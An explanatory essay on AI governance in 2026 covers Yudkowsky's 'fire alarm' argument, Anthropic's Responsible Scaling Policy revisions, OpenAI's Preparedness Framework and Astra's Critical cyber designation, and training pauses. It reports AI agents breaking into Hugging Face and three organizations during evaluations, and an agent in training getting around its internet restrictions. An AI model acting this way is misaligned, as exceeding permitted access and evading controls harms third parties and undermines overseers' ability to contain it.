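An expert committee would be the easiest of these devices to copy for AI, but it would have to work faster, because a capability that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold in five years. Court orders would be harder to copy, because the climate cases relied on emissions that governments already measured and targets they had accepted. Teichman and Zamir mention AI only briefly, as a technology that regulation may not keep up with. They also warn against treating all fast growth as a threat that needs a fierce response,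 and recommend close monitoring first.

### Will any event serve as an alarm?

Waiting for evidence works only if people recognize it when it arrives. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued that they won't. He began with a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

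He concluded that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) will produce signs like the smoke, but nothing like the alarm. When a computer does something impressive, people can always say that the task was easier than they thought, and sometimes they are right. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov showed mostly that a machine could play chess well without general intelligence.

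Experts may not recognize the signs of a coming breakthrough either. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away. He and his brother achieved it two years later. At a conference where prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively.

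The incidents of 2026 partly test his argument. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused some of its training, a US senator opened an inquiry, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to control its pace. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump rejected new guardrails.

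The attack therefore changed what some companies did, but people did not agree on what it meant, much as Yudkowsky would have expected. It is only a partial test of his view, because he was writing about signs that AGI is near, and a break-in mainly shows that developers have poor control over their models. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* calls this kind of event a "warning shot" and reserves "fire alarm" for an achievement that people widely agree means AGI is close.

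One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested another reason people obey fire alarms: they have practised since childhood. If so, people could choose a somewhat arbitrary signal in advance and train themselves to respond to it.

### If-then commitments

Developers have tried to create such signals for themselves through if-then commitments, in which a company names a capability in advance and the safeguards it will adopt if a model reaches it. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a developer that promises stronger security, limits on use and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

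Anthropic (2023) was the first major AI company to publish a policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It set out AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own, measured as a 50% success rate on a list of test tasks. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities were about to exceed the company's safeguards.

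Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy left AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) undefined and committed the company to defining it before training any ASL-3 model. The policy compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it".

An if-then commitment eases the evidence dilemma because a company can make one without forecasting when a capability will arrive. If progress stalls, the company never has to introduce the most expensive safeguards. But it needs a test that detects the capability, and it has to finish the safeguards before the capability becomes dangerous.

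### A margin for growth

Anthropic's first policy accounted for growth by requiring regular tests with a safety buffer. It measured growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional computing power. A model trained with twice the compute and a method twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

Anthropic tested models for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements made after training. The tests had to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Because models were tested again after at most a fourfold increase, one that just avoided the warning in one test could not become dangerous before the next.

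The time this left for building safeguards depends on the growth rate. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, with better algorithms and more hardware each contributing a little over threefold, it grows sixfold in 9.3 months. The table shows the time left in the worst case, when a model reaches the warning level just after a test.

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Time left after the warning |
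|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 6.3 months |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 3.3 months |
| 7.2 months (fourfold growth) | 4-fold | 2.1 months |

If the safeguards took a year to build, a company that tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute would need a 40-fold buffer instead of a sixfold one. The calculation assumes that dangerous capabilities grow smoothly with effective compute. A new method that caused a sudden jump in capabilities could use up the whole buffer at once.

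Anthropic changed both parts of this system in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It lengthened the three-month interval to six months because teams had been testing often but not thoroughly enough. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further growth would affect the results, because the science of evaluation was too immature to support an exact number. Both reasons are sensible, but outsiders can check an exact margin more easily than an informal estimate.

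In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each level's tests one level ahead. In May, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the biological and chemical risk at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, not from theft.

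### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 2026, ended the company's general promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the earlier promise as a commitment to stop development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models in only two situations. One is when it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them.

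The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also has to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and it will publicly grade its progress on them. Every three to six months, it has to publish a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts will review some of these reports.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Second, governments acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, a single company may be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. The research organization RAND judged that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

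Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would also serve as a warning to other companies and governments. By its own account, this mostly failed. It introduced the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution while unsure whether they were needed, and that uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

The threshold for AI research may have the same problem. In version 3.0, Anthropic set it at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up roughly twofold, but it used a different baseline. Even if the baselines matched, the estimate would be right at the threshold, and its plausible range would extend above and below it.

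Anthropic defends the new limits on its promise to pause by arguing that if one company stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. But every company in a close race can make the same argument. When GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index, it was two points ahead of Anthropic's best model, or less than two months of progress at the recent rate. With gaps this small, no company is likely to have the significant lead that would oblige Anthropic to wait.

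Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. Frequent revision suits a fast-moving technology, but a company can also use it to escape a rule that has become inconvenient. California, New York and the European Union now expect or require developers to publish frameworks of this kind, which makes changes easier to see but still lets companies largely choose their own thresholds.

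### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is similar to Anthropic's policy, calls its two upper levels of cyber capability High and Critical. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High, which it did as a precaution. Less than seven months later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's step |
|---|---|
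| 5 February | releases GPT-5.3-Codex and treats it as High |
| 6 August | concludes that Astra might be Critical |
| 18 August | explains why it is pacing development |
| 1 September | designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | begins releasing Astra |

OpenAI reached its August decision quickly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on expert assessments and evaluations "over the past few days". *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier models had been at High and that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

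OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold in advance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a Critical model, given suitable tools and access, can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing every stage. OpenAI had also decided that such a model would need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. However, OpenAI did not specify those safeguards in the April 2025 version of the framework, and said it would halt development until it had.

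The company therefore had to decide much of its response under pressure. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident had added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company had "significantly strengthened" the protections against harmful cyber actions by the release, four weeks after the first conclusion.

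Safeguards introduced early can disrupt ordinary users' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt long tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, users may have to review the flagged action, while tasks that run through OpenAI's programming interface stop. With more time, OpenAI might have made its safeguards more precise.

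The framework still helped, because OpenAI had named the level beforehand, which gave its staff an agreed reason to slow down a valuable product. They acted when they could not rule out the danger instead of waiting for proof. But a company that begins preparing for Critical when a model reaches High should not count on having more than seven months. If a safeguard takes a year to build, work on it has to start five months before a model reaches High. The interval may have been even shorter, because GPT-5.3-Codex may not quite have reached the High threshold.

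### Pausing after incidents or pacing in advance

The training pauses of 2026 mostly followed incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured evaluations. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused again after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, and it later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

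A company that pauses after an incident doesn't need a forecast, because it knows which failure to fix and can resume once it has fixed it. But the harm has to happen first, and someone has to notice it. OpenAI took about a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, and Anthropic disclosed its evaluation problems three months after they began in April. A capability that doubles every four months grows by only 8% in two weeks, so the pauses themselves gained little time and their value depends on what the companies repaired.

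Other proposals are based on the trend, including the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Altman promised to match it.

Pacing AI development in advance would give safety work time before the next incident, but it means delaying useful products because of a forecast. If growth slows by itself, the delay will have brought little benefit. An agreement could also protect the companies that are ahead when it begins, including Anthropic, and competitors that jointly limit their output may break antitrust law. If only some companies take part, the rest can catch up, the same problem that led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause.

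The US government objects to slowing down AI development at all. In late September, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to stifle AI. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. The government's objection, that delay is the main danger, is strongest against broad limits on development and weaker against independent evaluation, which the accord partly adopts.

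Since October, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 have overtaken the models that led in September, so the pauses did not become a lasting halt. Outside scrutiny has increased, most visibly in METR's assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic's redactions still prevent the public from checking the growth rate that a pacing agreement would depend on.
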